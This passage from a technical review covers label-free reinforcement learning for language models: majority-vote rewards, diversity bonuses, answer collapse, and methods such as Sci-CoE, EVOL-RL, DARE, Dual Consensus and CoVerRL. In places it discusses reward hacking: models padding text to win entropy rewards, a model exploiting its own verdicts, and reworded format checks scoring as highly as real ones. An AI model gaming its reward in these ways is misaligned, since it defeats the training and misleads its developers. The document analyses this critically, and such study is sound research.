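R-Zero training cut the number of clusters in use by about a quarter but the effective number of clusters by more than half. One cluster held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average. Almost all of them asked for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

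Prism multiplies the reward for a suitably difficult question by

1 + 5 × exp(−visits to its cluster / average visits per cluster).

A question earns six times the basic reward if its cluster is unvisited, 2.8 times if the cluster has had an average number of visits, and barely more than the basic reward if it has had five times the average. Visit counts carry over from round to round. A question earns nothing if fewer than 50% or more than 90% of the solver's answers agree, a rule meant to stop the model from filling rare clusters with nonsense.

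As Mishra acknowledges, the wider coverage is weaker evidence than it looks because the reward and the measurement use the same clusters. An independent embedding model might show less improvement. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 79.6% with R-Zero to 81.0%, but this 1.4-point gain is smaller than the standard error of about 1.8 points for a test of that size. With a weight of 1 or 8 instead of 5, accuracy was lower than R-Zero's.

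Prism also beat R-Zero on the other six mathematics tests, but the comparison may be less controlled than it appears. Mishra says the R-Zero figures come from a new run under identical conditions. However, on five of the seven tests they match the figures in *R-Diverse* to two decimal places, and two separate training runs would almost never match that closely.

### A diversity score that never changed

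Another way to measure a dataset's diversity is to ask a language model to judge it, which might seem to avoid the problems with wording and clusters. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) tested such a judge on a commercial platform for AI agents. Before the platform fine-tuned a model on records of agents' work, the judge scored the records' diversity from 0 to 1 and could block a set that was too uniform. Its instructions were to reward a wide range of starting tasks and to penalise sets in which a few tasks supplied most of the records.

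In the setting the platform used, the judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, whatever the imbalance. The score stayed the same after the researchers removed every mention of imbalance from the judge's instructions. Across all tests, the judge gave the same score at all four levels of imbalance in 9 of 37 configurations. All nine used the smallest of three judge models. That model ran 33 of the 37 configurations, so the count alone is weak evidence against it, but on identical inputs both larger models' scores changed with the imbalance.

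Nobody had noticed the fault, because the judge always returned a plausible number and never an error. The test that exposed it removes the property the score is supposed to reflect and checks whether the score changes. This test is easy to run and would work for any diversity measure. An explicit rule also fixed the fault. When the instructions capped the score at 0.10 if one task supplied more than half the records, the judge's score stayed within the cap in 30 of 30 runs, whereas the original wording had never produced so low a score on the same inputs. The input already included the degree of imbalance as a number, though, so a line of code could have applied the rule without a judge.

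### Why falling diversity doesn't prove hacking

Suppose a model answers 7 to a question 60% of the time and 3 the other 40%, and after training it always answers 7. The effective number of answers falls from 1.96 to 1. Accuracy rises from 60% to 100% if 7 is right, but falls from 40% to zero if 3 is right. Any measure that uses only the outputs has the same value in both cases, so no formula or threshold can distinguish them.

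A small number of true answers can. With 100 labelled questions, the standard error of the model's accuracy is at most 5 points, which is easily enough to notice a collapse. The appropriate comparison depends on what the diversity measure covers:

| Diversity measure | How it can mislead | True measure to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy or number of final answers | Falls in the same way for right and wrong majorities | Pass@1, and label accuracy on the training questions |
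| Pass@k | Guessing raises it when there are few options | Pass@1 |
| Variety of correct methods | Says nothing about how often the model is right | Pass@1 |
| Wording of checks, including the Vendi score | Paraphrases raise it | False-positive rate, and share of correct solutions rejected |
| Information in verdicts about which solution | A format check can score as well as a perfect one | The same two error rates |
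| Word sequences or topics in questions | Longer questions, new wording or a shared embedding raise it | Label accuracy on those questions, and pass@1 on an outside test |

Some measures change early enough to be useful. Pass@256 fell while pass@1 was still rising slowly, so it can show that a model is losing rare correct answers before ordinary accuracy falls. Repetition among the questions a model sets itself also appears early, within 50 steps in R-Zero. The flip rate that Lin and colleagues track in majority voting dropped before accuracy did. But nobody has established a level of repetition or a flip rate at which training should stop, and both can change in the same direction during healthy training. A change in these measures is therefore a reason to check some of the model's answers against known correct ones, and to use the results to decide whether to stop.

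A diversity measure also becomes a less reliable early warning once it is part of the reward, as with R-Zero's wording penalty and Prism's clusters. A team that rewards one kind of variety therefore needs to monitor another. For example, it could reward topic coverage and have people compare the solution methods in a random sample.

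## Rewarding variety and its limits

A consensus reward encourages a model to make its outputs agree, so an obvious remedy is to reward variety as well. Sci-CoE rewards variety in the wording of its checks. Other methods, built on majority voting, reward it in answers or in the reasoning behind them. Such rewards can stop outputs from becoming identical, but most don't distinguish useful variety from useless variety.

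### Typical wording, different directions

Sci-CoE adds two terms to the consensus reward of each check. He and colleagues call the result a geometric reward, because the terms depend on where the checks lie in the space of an embedding model. For the M strategies that the model writes for one question, the steps are:

1. A fixed embedding model turns each strategy j into a vector zⱼ.
2. The average of these vectors is the centre, μ.
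3. The reliability score is 1 − dⱼ / max d, where dⱼ is the distance from zⱼ to the centre and max d is the largest such distance among the M strategies.
4. Principal component analysis finds the two directions in which the vectors vary most and flattens them onto that plane. Each strategy then has an angle θⱼ, as seen from the centre.
5. The diversity score is the average of 1 − cos(θⱼ − θₖ) over all the other strategies k. A strategy in the same direction contributes 0, one at a right angle 1, and one in the opposite direction 2.

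The verifier's reward is then

consensus + 0.5 × reliability + 0.5 × diversity.

The diversity term is meant to stop the model from repeatedly writing one kind of check. On its own, it could reward nonsense, because off-topic text also counts as diverse. The reliability term therefore gives higher rewards to strategies that are close to the typical one, on the assumption that typical strategies are less likely to be hallucinated or off topic.

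### What the angles miss

The formulas have some consequences that He and colleagues do not discuss. Give each strategy an arrow of length 1 in its direction, lay the arrows end to end, and let R be the distance from the start of the chain to its end. The cosines over all pairs, counting each arrow with itself, add up to R², so the average diversity score is

(M² − R²) / (M(M − 1)).

The score depends only on R and is highest when the arrows cancel, which makes R = 0. Four checks at right angles to one another have R = 0 and score 16/12, or 1.33. Two pairs of duplicates pointing in opposite directions also have R = 0 and get the same score, even though they contain only two kinds of check instead of four.

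Both geometric terms also ignore overall scale. Reliability is a ratio of distances, and an angle doesn't depend on distance at all, so shrinking the whole cloud of vectors a hundredfold leaves every score unchanged (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Four near-paraphrases can therefore score like four unrelated checks. Here are the average scores for the earlier example with four solutions, assuming that checks with different wordings lie evenly around the centre at equal distances:

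| Four checks | Consensus | Reliability | Diversity | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the format check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| The format check in four wordings | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| A perfectly accurate check in four wordings | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| The four different checks | 0.42 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 1.08 |

(Exact copies have no angle, and the first row assumes that the software gives them all the same one. Reliability is zero in the other rows because the farthest check always scores zero, and here all four are equally far away.)

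Rewording the format check raises the reward, while replacing it with four checks that catch different mistakes lowers it. The geometric terms penalise word-for-word repetition, but a model can avoid the penalty without checking anything new. Once every solution passes every check, the consensus term no longer distinguishes between checks, so the reward depends only on their wording.

The flattening loses information too. Sixteen strategies can differ along as many as fifteen independent directions, of which the angles use two.

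The terms also do too little to help the lone accurate check among nine copies of the format check. Its consensus reward was −1, while each copy's was 1. If its embedding lies some way from theirs, it gets the highest possible diversity score, 2, but a reliability score of 0, because it is the farthest from the centre. Each copy gets 0.22 for diversity and 0.89 for reliability. The totals are 0 for the accurate check and 1.56 for each copy, so training would still favour the copies. The accurate check would match the copies' total only if the diversity weight rose from 0.5 to about 1.4. A nonsensical check that rejected every solution would match it at the same weight, because it would get the same scores.

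No reported run shows a model learning to exploit any of this. He and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with the full reward, its strategies for judging solutions to GPQA-Diamond questions were more accurate at the end of training than at the start. This counts against reworded format checks having taken over, but the fastest improvement came in the labelled stage. Their ablation switches on both geometric terms at once, and the gain in the solver's accuracy was small enough that it could be due to chance, so it isn't known whether either term helps by itself or whether 0.5 is a good weight.

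### Too weak, too strong, and in between

It is easier to work out how strong a reward for variety needs to be for answers, because only the probability of each answer has to be tracked. Hwang and Hwang (2026) study this for a single question in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* They use "exploration" for any term that keeps a model's answers spread out, and ask which distributions of answers are stable, meaning that training returns to them after a small disturbance.

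Their simplest case rewards each answer by the probability that another sample agrees with it, and adds a term of strength c that pulls all n possible answers towards equal probability. Below c = 1/n, the only stable distributions have one dominant answer. Above c = n/(4(n − 1)), the only stable distribution is uniform. Between these values both kinds are stable, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts.

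With ten possible answers the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. If one answer leads and the other nine are equally likely, the formulas give these final probabilities for the leader:

| Strength c | Leader starts at 20% | Leader starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.20 | 10% | 76% |
| 0.30 | 10% | 10% |

A final probability of 10% means the model picks among the ten answers at random. This exploration avoids collapse only by removing all of the model's preferences, including any correct one. The middle row also shows why less exploration is needed when it is added early. A strength of 0.20 is enough to keep a leading answer with 20% of the probability from taking over, but not one that has already reached 30%.

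The boundaries depend heavily on the reward, so a strength tuned for one consensus reward may do nothing under another. For the majority-vote reward with ten answers and groups of 16, the boundaries are 0.36 and 0.77 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Some familiar settings don't count as exploration in this sense. Raising the sampling temperature changes how fast the model collapses but not whether it does. A KL penalty counteracts collapse, but the usual coefficient of 0.001 is hundreds of times too small by Hwang and Hwang's rough comparison. GRPO also divides the reward, but not the penalty, by the reward's standard deviation. That standard deviation shrinks as the answers become more alike, so the penalty gets weaker relative to the reward as the model collapses.

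### A bonus for rare answers

A more targeted form of exploration gives each sample a bonus of

c × log(G / number of samples with the same answer),

where G is the group size and the logarithm is natural. An answer that appears once in a group of eight gets 2.08c, and one that appears seven times gets 0.13c.

The strength this bonus needs follows from a group that has nearly collapsed, with G − 1 samples of the leading answer and one of another. Each leading sample earns 1 from the vote plus c·log(G/(G − 1)). The lone sample earns nothing from the vote and c·log G from the bonus. The lone sample comes out ahead when

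c > 1 / log(G − 1).

Below that threshold the leader keeps gaining, and above it the rare answer recovers.

This assumes that the bonus joins the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The division then scales both parts alike and doesn't change which sample is ahead. If the bonus comes in after the division, only the vote has been scaled. The standard deviation of rewards that are all 0 or 1 can't exceed 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the gap between winning and losing answers, and the bonus has to be larger to make up for that. Hwang and Hwang computed these thresholds for free-form answers, assuming one leading answer and equally likely others:

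| Group size | Bonus before the division | After it, answers still spread | After it, already collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.514 | 1.375 | 1.554 |
| 16 | 0.369 | 0.938 | 1.526 |
| 64 | 0.241 | 0.565 | 1.946 |

A bonus added late must be 2.3 to 2.7 times as strong to keep a spread-out model from collapsing, or up to 3.2 times as strong when there are only ten possible answers. Reversing a collapse requires an even stronger bonus. The standard deviation is 0.33 when seven of eight votes match, which triples the gap, and 0.12 when 63 of 64 match, which multiplies it by eight.

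The predictions agreed well with experiments on a small language model. Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer 64 ten-option questions with a single letter, using four group sizes and both placements of the bonus. All 16 runs at 0.8 times the predicted threshold collapsed, and none of the 16 runs at about 1.2 times did.

### What the bonus kept, and what it cost

They then tried the bonus on written solutions, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, groups of eight, and 128 problems from MATH-500. They used the true answers to choose problems so that the model's most common answer was wrong on about half of them. These are averages over six runs of 200 steps, in per cent, with a bonus of strength 0.6 added before the division:

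| | Before training | Majority vote | Majority vote with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that had collapsed | 0 | 72.5 | 0.6 |
| Pass@1 | 35.4 | 48.1 | 36.5 |
| Pass@32 | 81.6 | 56.1 | 71.0 |
| Accuracy of a vote over 32 samples | 53.7 | 50.4 | 51.8 |
| Best of 32, chosen by a separate scoring model | 60.3 | 52.6 | 56.9 |

A question counts as collapsed here if one answer makes up at least 95% of the samples that contain an answer. The bonus almost eliminated collapse and kept many correct answers that plain voting lost. But pass@1 was 11.6 points lower than with plain voting, because plain voting had concentrated the model's samples on its majority answers, and about half of those were right.

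Compared with the untrained model, the model trained with the bonus scored about one point higher on pass@1 but lower on every other measure of accuracy. On these problems, the bonus mostly limited the harm from the majority-vote reward. The problems are a hard test, since training with that reward did not make the majority answers more accurate even without the bonus. Results might be better on a set with fewer wrong majorities.

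As predicted, the effect of the bonus depended on where it was added. The same strength of 0.6 added after the division left 62% to 77% of questions collapsed. Across several strengths, the threshold fell between 0.45 and 0.6 for a bonus added before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 for one added after it. When a bonus of 0.8, well above the threshold, was added before the division, pass@1 fell to about 24% in two runs. In a third, the model stopped giving answers in the required format, and nearly every response ran until it hit the length limit.

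### Why the leading answer stays in front

A bonus for variety can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but Hwang and Hwang prove that it can't make that answer the most common one if the training update depends only on how common each answer is. Such training treats all answers alike, so swapping the labels of two answers would swap their updates.

Suppose 12 is correct but 30 starts out more likely. Before 12 could become more likely than 30, the two would have to be equally likely. Two equally likely answers receive the same push, so they stay tied. The model's equations are smooth and can be run backwards as well as forwards, so two answers tied at any moment must always have been tied. Since 12 started out less likely, it never becomes as likely as 30.

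The majority-vote reward, the pull towards equal probability, the rare-answer bonus and an entropy bonus on the answers to a single question all satisfy the condition. They can affect whether the model settles on one answer to a question, how soon and how firmly, but not which answer it settles on.

The theorem describes the average update for one question. In real training, the second most common answer can overtake the most common one by chance when the two are close, and training on one question can change the answer to another because the model uses the same parameters for both. In the MATH-500 runs, 14.7% of wrong majority answers became right with the bonus, compared with 9.9% without it, but 16.6% of right majority answers became wrong with the bonus, compared with 14.7% without it. With six runs of each kind, neither difference is statistically significant (the p-values are about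 0.08 and 0.14), and some of the changes only reflect noise in measuring the original majority.

A reward can systematically favour a correct minority only if it responds to something other than the vote count. Two methods do this with signals from the model's own text.

### Novelty within the majority

In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) reward novel reasoning but always score majority answers above other answers. Their method, EVOL-RL, gives a response between 0.5 and 1 if it has the majority answer and between −1 and −0.5 if it doesn't. The most novel response on each side of the vote gets the top of its range, and the least novel gets the bottom. An embedding model compares the reasoning in the group's responses, and a response counts as novel if it differs from the others on its side and has no near-duplicate anywhere in the group.

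When every sampled answer agrees, a plain vote gives no update. EVOL-RL still gives the most unusual response a reward of 1 and the most typical 0.5, so the model keeps learning to reach the same answer in different ways. As in Sci-CoE, however, the scale is relative, so if all the responses are close paraphrases, the method stretches their tiny differences over the full range.

A wrong majority answer still gets a higher reward than a correct minority answer, whatever the reasoning. But when votes are very scattered, some minority responses can score above the group's average reward. If novelty scores average one half and the most common answer has less than a sixth of the votes, that average is below −0.5, and the most novel minority responses exceed it.

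EVOL-RL also adds a bonus for entropy over tokens and loosens GRPO's upper clipping limit, so that rare, highly rewarded responses can gain probability faster. The table shows pass@1 and pass@16, in per cent, for Qwen3-4B-Base after training without labels on MATH-500:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 |
| TTRL (plain majority vote) | 10.0 / 28.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 |
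| EVOL-RL | 19.0 / 43.2 | 16.1 / 41.9 |
| EVOL-RL without the novelty reward | 12.1 / 27.0 | 11.1 / 34.8 |
| EVOL-RL without the entropy bonus | 18.3 / 38.5 | 14.7 / 34.3 |
| EVOL-RL without the looser clipping | 12.2 / 31.8 | 11.4 / 31.3 |

The novelty reward clearly matters here, but so does the clipping, which does not compare responses. When Zhou and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 instead, the novelty reward mattered less. Removing it lowered pass@16 on AIME 2025 from 42.0% to 37.4%, while removing the entropy bonus lowered pass@16 to 27.8%.

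Collapse is also easy to see on that small training set. After TTRL, the model's pass@1 and pass@16 on the 30 training problems were both 16.7%, so it was right every time on five problems and never on the other 25. After EVOL-RL, pass@1 was 20.6% and pass@16 was 40.9%.

EVOL-RL beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 points in pass@1 and 11.8 in pass@16 across two model sizes, three training sets and five tests. Rewarding variety did not reduce accuracy here, unlike with the rare-answer bonus. One likely reason is that Hwang and Hwang deliberately used a problem set in which many majority answers were wrong. Another is that most of these tests use problems outside the training set, where committing to the majority answers of the training problems needn't help. EVOL-RL had the lower pass@1 in only one of the 30 comparisons, in which an 8-billion-parameter model was tested on the same MATH-500 problems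 it had trained on.

Some evidence suggests that the extra variety is useful. Zhou and colleagues measured how often at least one sample was right when the majority answer was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. They also asked a larger model whether pairs of correct solutions to the AIME 2024 problems used different mathematical approaches. The rate rose from 11.1% before training to 22.2% after, which suggests that the variety goes beyond rewording, though the comparison rests on only 25 pairs before and 51 after.

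### Confidence as a tie-breaker

Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, reward every answer in the group instead of only the winner. Their method, DARE, weights each answer by its number of votes divided by its uncertainty, which is the average entropy of the tokens in the responses that led to it. The weights, rescaled to sum to 1, are the basic rewards. DARE then adds a bonus of

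α × (1 − share of votes) × (1 − uncertainty),

with α between 0 and 1, and discards answers whose weight is very small. The bonus enters before GRPO's division, where Hwang and Hwang found that a weaker one is enough.

Suppose seven of sixteen samples answer 12, four answer 15, and the other five are scattered. If all have an uncertainty of 0.2, the basic rewards for 12 and 15 are 0.44 and 0.25. Even with α at its maximum of 1, the bonus raises them to 0.89 and 0.85, so the more common answer still has the higher reward. But if the responses that answer 15 have an uncertainty of 0.1 and all the others 0.4, the basic rewards become 0.25 for 12 and 0.57 for 15, and the less common answer has the higher reward.

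Because the uncertainty depends on the text, DARE doesn't treat all answers alike, and Hwang and Hwang's theorem doesn't rule out that it can correct a wrong majority. Whether it does so more often than it overturns a right one depends on whether confident minority answers tend to be correct. Du and colleagues report that many correct minority answers have low uncertainty, but this doesn't show how many wrong ones do, and a model can be confidently wrong. The entropy-based rewards that led models to pad their responses with repeated text also favored low average token entropy.

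The reported gains are modest. The table gives pass@1 in per cent:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-1.7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 15.8 | 47.3 | 24.0 | 52.9 |
| DARE's basic reward only | 16.6 | 48.0 | 24.7 | 53.8 |
| Basic reward and bonus | 17.2 | 48.1 | 24.3 | 54.9 |
| Basic reward and discarding | 17.5 | 49.3 | 25.6 | 54.8 |
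| All three | 19.8 | 50.2 | 26.3 | 55.7 |

The bonus changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.1 points when added to the basic reward alone. When DARE also discarded the rarest answers, the bonus added 0.7 to 2.3 points, perhaps because it no longer rewarded stray mistakes. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or less there could easily be noise. The TTRL scores for the smaller model exactly match Zuo and colleagues' published figures on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA, which suggests that Du and colleagues copied them instead of repeating the training under their own conditions.

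## Adding evidence from outside the agreement

Rewarding variety can keep a model from losing a correct minority answer, but showing that the answer is correct requires other evidence. Such evidence is most useful if it is wrong on different questions from the majority vote. A second vote by the same model is the least independent source, because nearly the same parameters produce both votes. Votes from other models are more independent, and a program that runs the answer is more independent still.

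### Asking again in other words

*Co-rewarding* proposes two ways to get a second vote. The first rephrases each question and has the model answer both versions. As He, Zuo and colleagues formulate it, an answer earns 1 point for winning the vote on the original question and another for winning the vote on the rephrased one. Suppose a model mostly answers 30 to the original question because it misreads a phrase, but mostly answers 12 to a clearer rephrasing. Each answer then earns 1 point, so the reward no longer favours 30. But if the model makes the same algebra mistake under both wordings, 30 earns 2 points and the reward still favours it.

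The second way takes pseudo-labels from a teacher, a copy of the model that lags behind the trained model. This is a compromise between labels that change with the model at every step and the fixed labels that prevented collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments. But the delay may only postpone a collapse. If a teacher moved 1% of the way towards the trained model at each step, it would take in half of any lasting change within about 70 steps.

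*Co-rewarding* reports an average improvement of 3.31% over other label-free methods on mathematics tests, and 7.49% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The method requires either a model to do the rephrasing or memory for the second copy.

### Weakening the favourite answer

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, take the second vote from a deliberately altered copy of the model:

1. The model writes 16 answers as usual.
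2. A temporary copy takes one training step that makes its most confident tokens less likely. The loss for a token with probability p is −log(1 − p), which is largest for tokens near certainty.
3. The altered copy writes another 16 answers.
4. The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares, 2p₀p₁/(p₀ + p₁).

An answer that matches the pseudo-label earns 1. If the ordinary vote had a different winner, that answer earns 0.5.

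The harmonic mean is low if either share is low. Suppose the answer 30 gets 60% of the ordinary votes but only 10% of the altered copy's, while the answer 12 gets 25% and 30%. The harmonic means are 0.17 for 30 and 0.27 for 12, so 12 becomes the pseudo-label. If all the votes were pooled, 30 would win by 35% to 27.5%.

The formula does not account for correctness. If 30 were the correct answer, the formula would, given the same votes, replace a correct label with a wrong one. The method relies on correct answers surviving the alteration better than popular wrong answers do. The paper's proof that the method beats majority voting assumes that the alteration suppresses the popular wrong answer.

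Du, Cao and colleagues compared their method with both versions of Co-rewarding, training on about 14,000 DAPO problems. These are average scores, in per cent, on six mathematics tests and two general ones:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 40.0 | 44.9 |
| TTRL | 27.8 | 46.4 | 50.2 |
| *Co-rewarding*, rephrased questions | 30.6 | 46.7 | 50.2 |
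| *Co-rewarding*, slower copy | 29.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| *Dual Consensus* | 31.4 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| True answers | 31.5 | 47.8 | 53.5 |

All three second votes clearly helped the Llama model. For the Qwen models, no method beat TTRL by more than a point, and on the largest model, training with true answers still scored 2.6 points higher than the best label-free method. The rephrased questions came from Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size of the largest one in the table, so the version that used them had some outside help.

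The second vote may not explain much of Dual Consensus's lead. When Du, Cao and colleagues chose labels by ordinary majority vote but kept the rest of the method, the 8-billion-parameter model's average on five tests fell only from 56.3% to 56.0%. The timing of training on the altered copy's answers mattered more. Starting immediately, instead of waiting until the ordinary votes mostly agreed, cut the average to 53.4%.

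Dual Consensus uses twice as many answers per question as a single vote of 16, and the size of its altering step needs tuning for each model, which is hard without labels. Du, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough bias leads both votes to the same wrong answer, which training then reinforces.

### A verifier trained on the majority's labels

Checking a solution is a different task from writing one, so the same model may make different mistakes at it. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, use this difference to filter the majority vote. One model plays both roles, and each question goes through these steps:

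1. As solver, the model writes 32 solutions. The most common answer is the proposed label.
2. As verifier, it checks up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer. It works through each one in writing and ends with a verdict of correct or wrong.
3. Unless more than half of these verdicts are "correct", the question drops out of this round of training.
4. If the question stays in, the solver earns a reward for matching the proposed label. The verifier earns a reward for accepting the majority solutions, and for rejecting a solution with the rarest answer in an equal number of checks.
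5. After each verdict of "wrong", the model writes six revised solutions, which earn a reward if they reach the majority answer.

The filter can't replace a wrong label with a right one. It can only stop the model from training on that question.

Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH training set. With plain TTRL, reward accuracy started near 95% and fell to about 80%, while label accuracy stayed around 70%. With CoVerRL, reward accuracy stayed above 90% and label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%.

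The two label accuracies aren't quite comparable if CoVerRL's covers only the questions that pass the filter, which seems likely. The verifier's error rates allow a rough estimate of the filter's effect. During training, the share of wrong samples the verifier caught rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, and it discarded about 5% of correct ones throughout. If the same rates apply to whole questions, better filtering alone would have raised label accuracy from 75% to about 82%. The other 6 points would have to come from more accurate majority votes, with the share of right answers before filtering rising from about 71% to 79%. So CoVerRL probably did improve the votes, but by less than the 13-point rise in label accuracy.

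### Where the benchmark gains come from

On three mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond, CoVerRL beat TTRL by an average of 5.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 5.9 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 4.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. Each model could check its answer and revise it once before scoring, but only CoVerRL had trained models to do this. The gains on first attempts were 3.8, 3.2 and 2.7 points.

Pan and colleagues also removed parts of the method for the smallest model. Averaging the four tests gives these scores, in per cent:

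| Training | First attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| CoVerRL | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| CoVerRL without the filter | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| CoVerRL without verifier training | 33.4 | 33.5 |
| CoVerRL with the ordinary clipping limit | 34.4 | 34.7 |

The filter accounts for about 2 of the 5.7 points after revision. Most of the rest remains when the model trains on every majority label, as long as it also learns to check and revise.

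The last row matters for the comparison with TTRL because CoVerRL, like EVOL-RL, uses a looser upper clipping limit than TTRL. When both use the ordinary limit, CoVerRL's lead shrinks to 1.3 points on first attempts and 1.7 after revision. Pan and colleagues had a good reason to use different limits, because TTRL collapsed with the looser one. But this means that much of CoVerRL's gain comes from making the looser limit safe to use, and less comes directly from cleaner labels.

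CoVerRL requires little extra computation. It trained on 6% to 20% more samples per step than TTRL, but drew 32 first attempts per question compared with TTRL's 64.

### How the majority's labels can expose its errors

The mix of training examples may explain why a verifier trained to accept majority answers learns to reject some of them. Suppose the majority answer is right on 75 of 100 questions and the rarest answer is always wrong. If the verifier checks one solution of each kind per question, 75 of the solutions it checks are correct and 125 are wrong. It earns a reward for accepting the 75 correct solutions and the 25 wrong ones that won the vote, and for rejecting the other 100 wrong ones.

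The verifier's input doesn't include the vote count. If popular wrong solutions look much like unpopular ones, its best policy is to reject both, and it then misses the reward on only 25 of 200 checks. Rejecting a popular wrong solution also removes that question from training, so the remaining labels are more accurate and the verifier learns more from them.

This argument fails when popular wrong solutions look more like correct ones, for instance by following a familiar method with one subtle mistake. The verifier then gets more reward for accepting them, and training makes it better at recognising popular answers instead of correct ones. About half of the wrong samples still passed at the end of training. Pan and colleagues show that the verifier caught about 40% of wrong samples when the majority answer had more than 20% of the votes. But 20% is a low threshold, so this result doesn't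 show how well the verifier does on a wrong answer with 90% of the votes.

One of their examples shows that the solver and verifier can make the same mistake. The question asks for the angle between two lines, which is 90°. The solver got a sign wrong in one line's direction, computed about 114.8°, and then wrote 120° for no clear reason. The verifier made the same sign mistake and rejected the solution only because 120° didn't match the calculation. The revised attempt got the sign right. If the solver had written 114.8°, it would have matched the verifier's calculation. Having the verifier commit to its own answer first, as Zhou did with a judge, would help little here, because its answer would often be the majority answer.

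The verifier's accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, the share of correct verdicts rose from 54.0% to 86.5%, but about 77% of the solutions were correct by the end, so accepting all of them would have scored about 77%. On AIME 2024, the trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base gave correct verdicts 48.9% of the time. Only a tenth of its solutions were correct, so rejecting all of them would have scored about 90%. The filter is therefore weakest on hard problems, where the majority answer is most often wrong.

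The verifier can also collapse. When Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an existing method for training a model to verify and revise, the verifier learned to reject almost everything, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero. They blame an imbalance between accepted and rejected examples, which CoVerRL avoids by using equal numbers of each. They also switched from GRPO to PPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. In another run, the verifier gave its verdicts without extended reasoning. Within 100 steps its responses shrank from over 500 tokens to little more than the verdict, and it was less accurate than the verifier that reasoned.

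### Votes from several models

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, replace the single model with four from different developers: Qwen2.5-7B, GLM-4-9B, InternLM3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B. In their method, RLCCF, each model writes 16 answers to a question. Each model's votes are weighted by the share of its answers that match its most common one. The answer with the highest weighted total becomes the pseudo-label for all four models, and each model trains on its own 16 answers.

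The four models trained on 700 mathematics problems without using the answers. Across four tests, the average accuracy of the group's vote rose from 48.7% to 50.9%. Training the same models separately with TTRL lowered that average to 48.1%. The individual models gained less from the shared labels. Compared with TTRL, GLM and Llama scored 1.5 points higher, and the other two gained 0.3 points or less.

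Weighting each model's votes by how often it agrees with itself made the group 1.3 points more accurate than counting all votes equally. This is reasonable at the start of training, because each model's self-agreement correlated strongly with its accuracy on MATH-500. But a model that collapses to a single answer gets the most weight. Suppose four models each produce 16 samples. Three of them answer 12 in half of their samples and scatter the rest, while the fourth always answers 30. The answer 12 gets 24 votes at a weight of 0.5, for a total of 12, while 30 gets 16 votes at a weight of 1, for a total of 16, so the collapsed model sets the label for all four.

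Yuan and colleagues argue that different models' biases cancel, but their derivation assumes that the biases are independent and average to zero. Kohli's panel of nine models was only about as informative as two independent votes, so four models probably still share many mistakes. Training them on the same labels could make their mistakes more alike over time, and three training passes through 700 problems may be too few to show this effect.

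The method requires running four models at once. For anyone who wants to train all four, however, it generates fewer answers than TTRL, because the group shares 64 answers per question while TTRL drew 64 for each model.

### Checks that run outside the model

A compiler or proof checker applies the same rules no matter how much the model changes during training. He, Zuo and colleagues argue that such checks suit tasks where finding a solution is much harder than confirming one. For example, finding a formula for an integral can take ingenuity, but a computer can test a proposed formula numerically at a few points. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that the proof checker Lean can verify in seconds.

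The remaining errors are mostly in how people or models set up the check, as with unit tests that have the wrong expected output. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but that statement may not exactly match the original question. The main difficulty is turning each task into something a computer can check, which is impractical for many explanations in chemistry or medicine. Methods for those fields still rely on people for part of the data, such as the true answers in Sci-CoE's labelled first stage or the human-written examples in R-Few.

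He, Zuo and colleagues also tested whether a model can do an easy check by itself. They used Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 5 and 7 and a target of 24, one solution is (5 + 7) × 2, which takes some searching to find but only two operations to check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. The model wrote an expression, and its reward was its own judgment, made under a separate prompt, of whether the expression used each number exactly once and reached the target.

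Both models solved more new puzzles than with an entropy-based reward. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%. He, Zuo and colleagues attribute the drop to the model exploiting its own verdicts. Accuracy above 50% is weak evidence against reward hacking, because random verdicts would be right half the time. The true score kept rising throughout, which is stronger evidence.

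The result depended on the wording of the verification prompt. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two prompts, the one that told it to reject malformed expressions immediately and not to look for its own solution. An instruction-tuned version of the model succeeded with both, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%.

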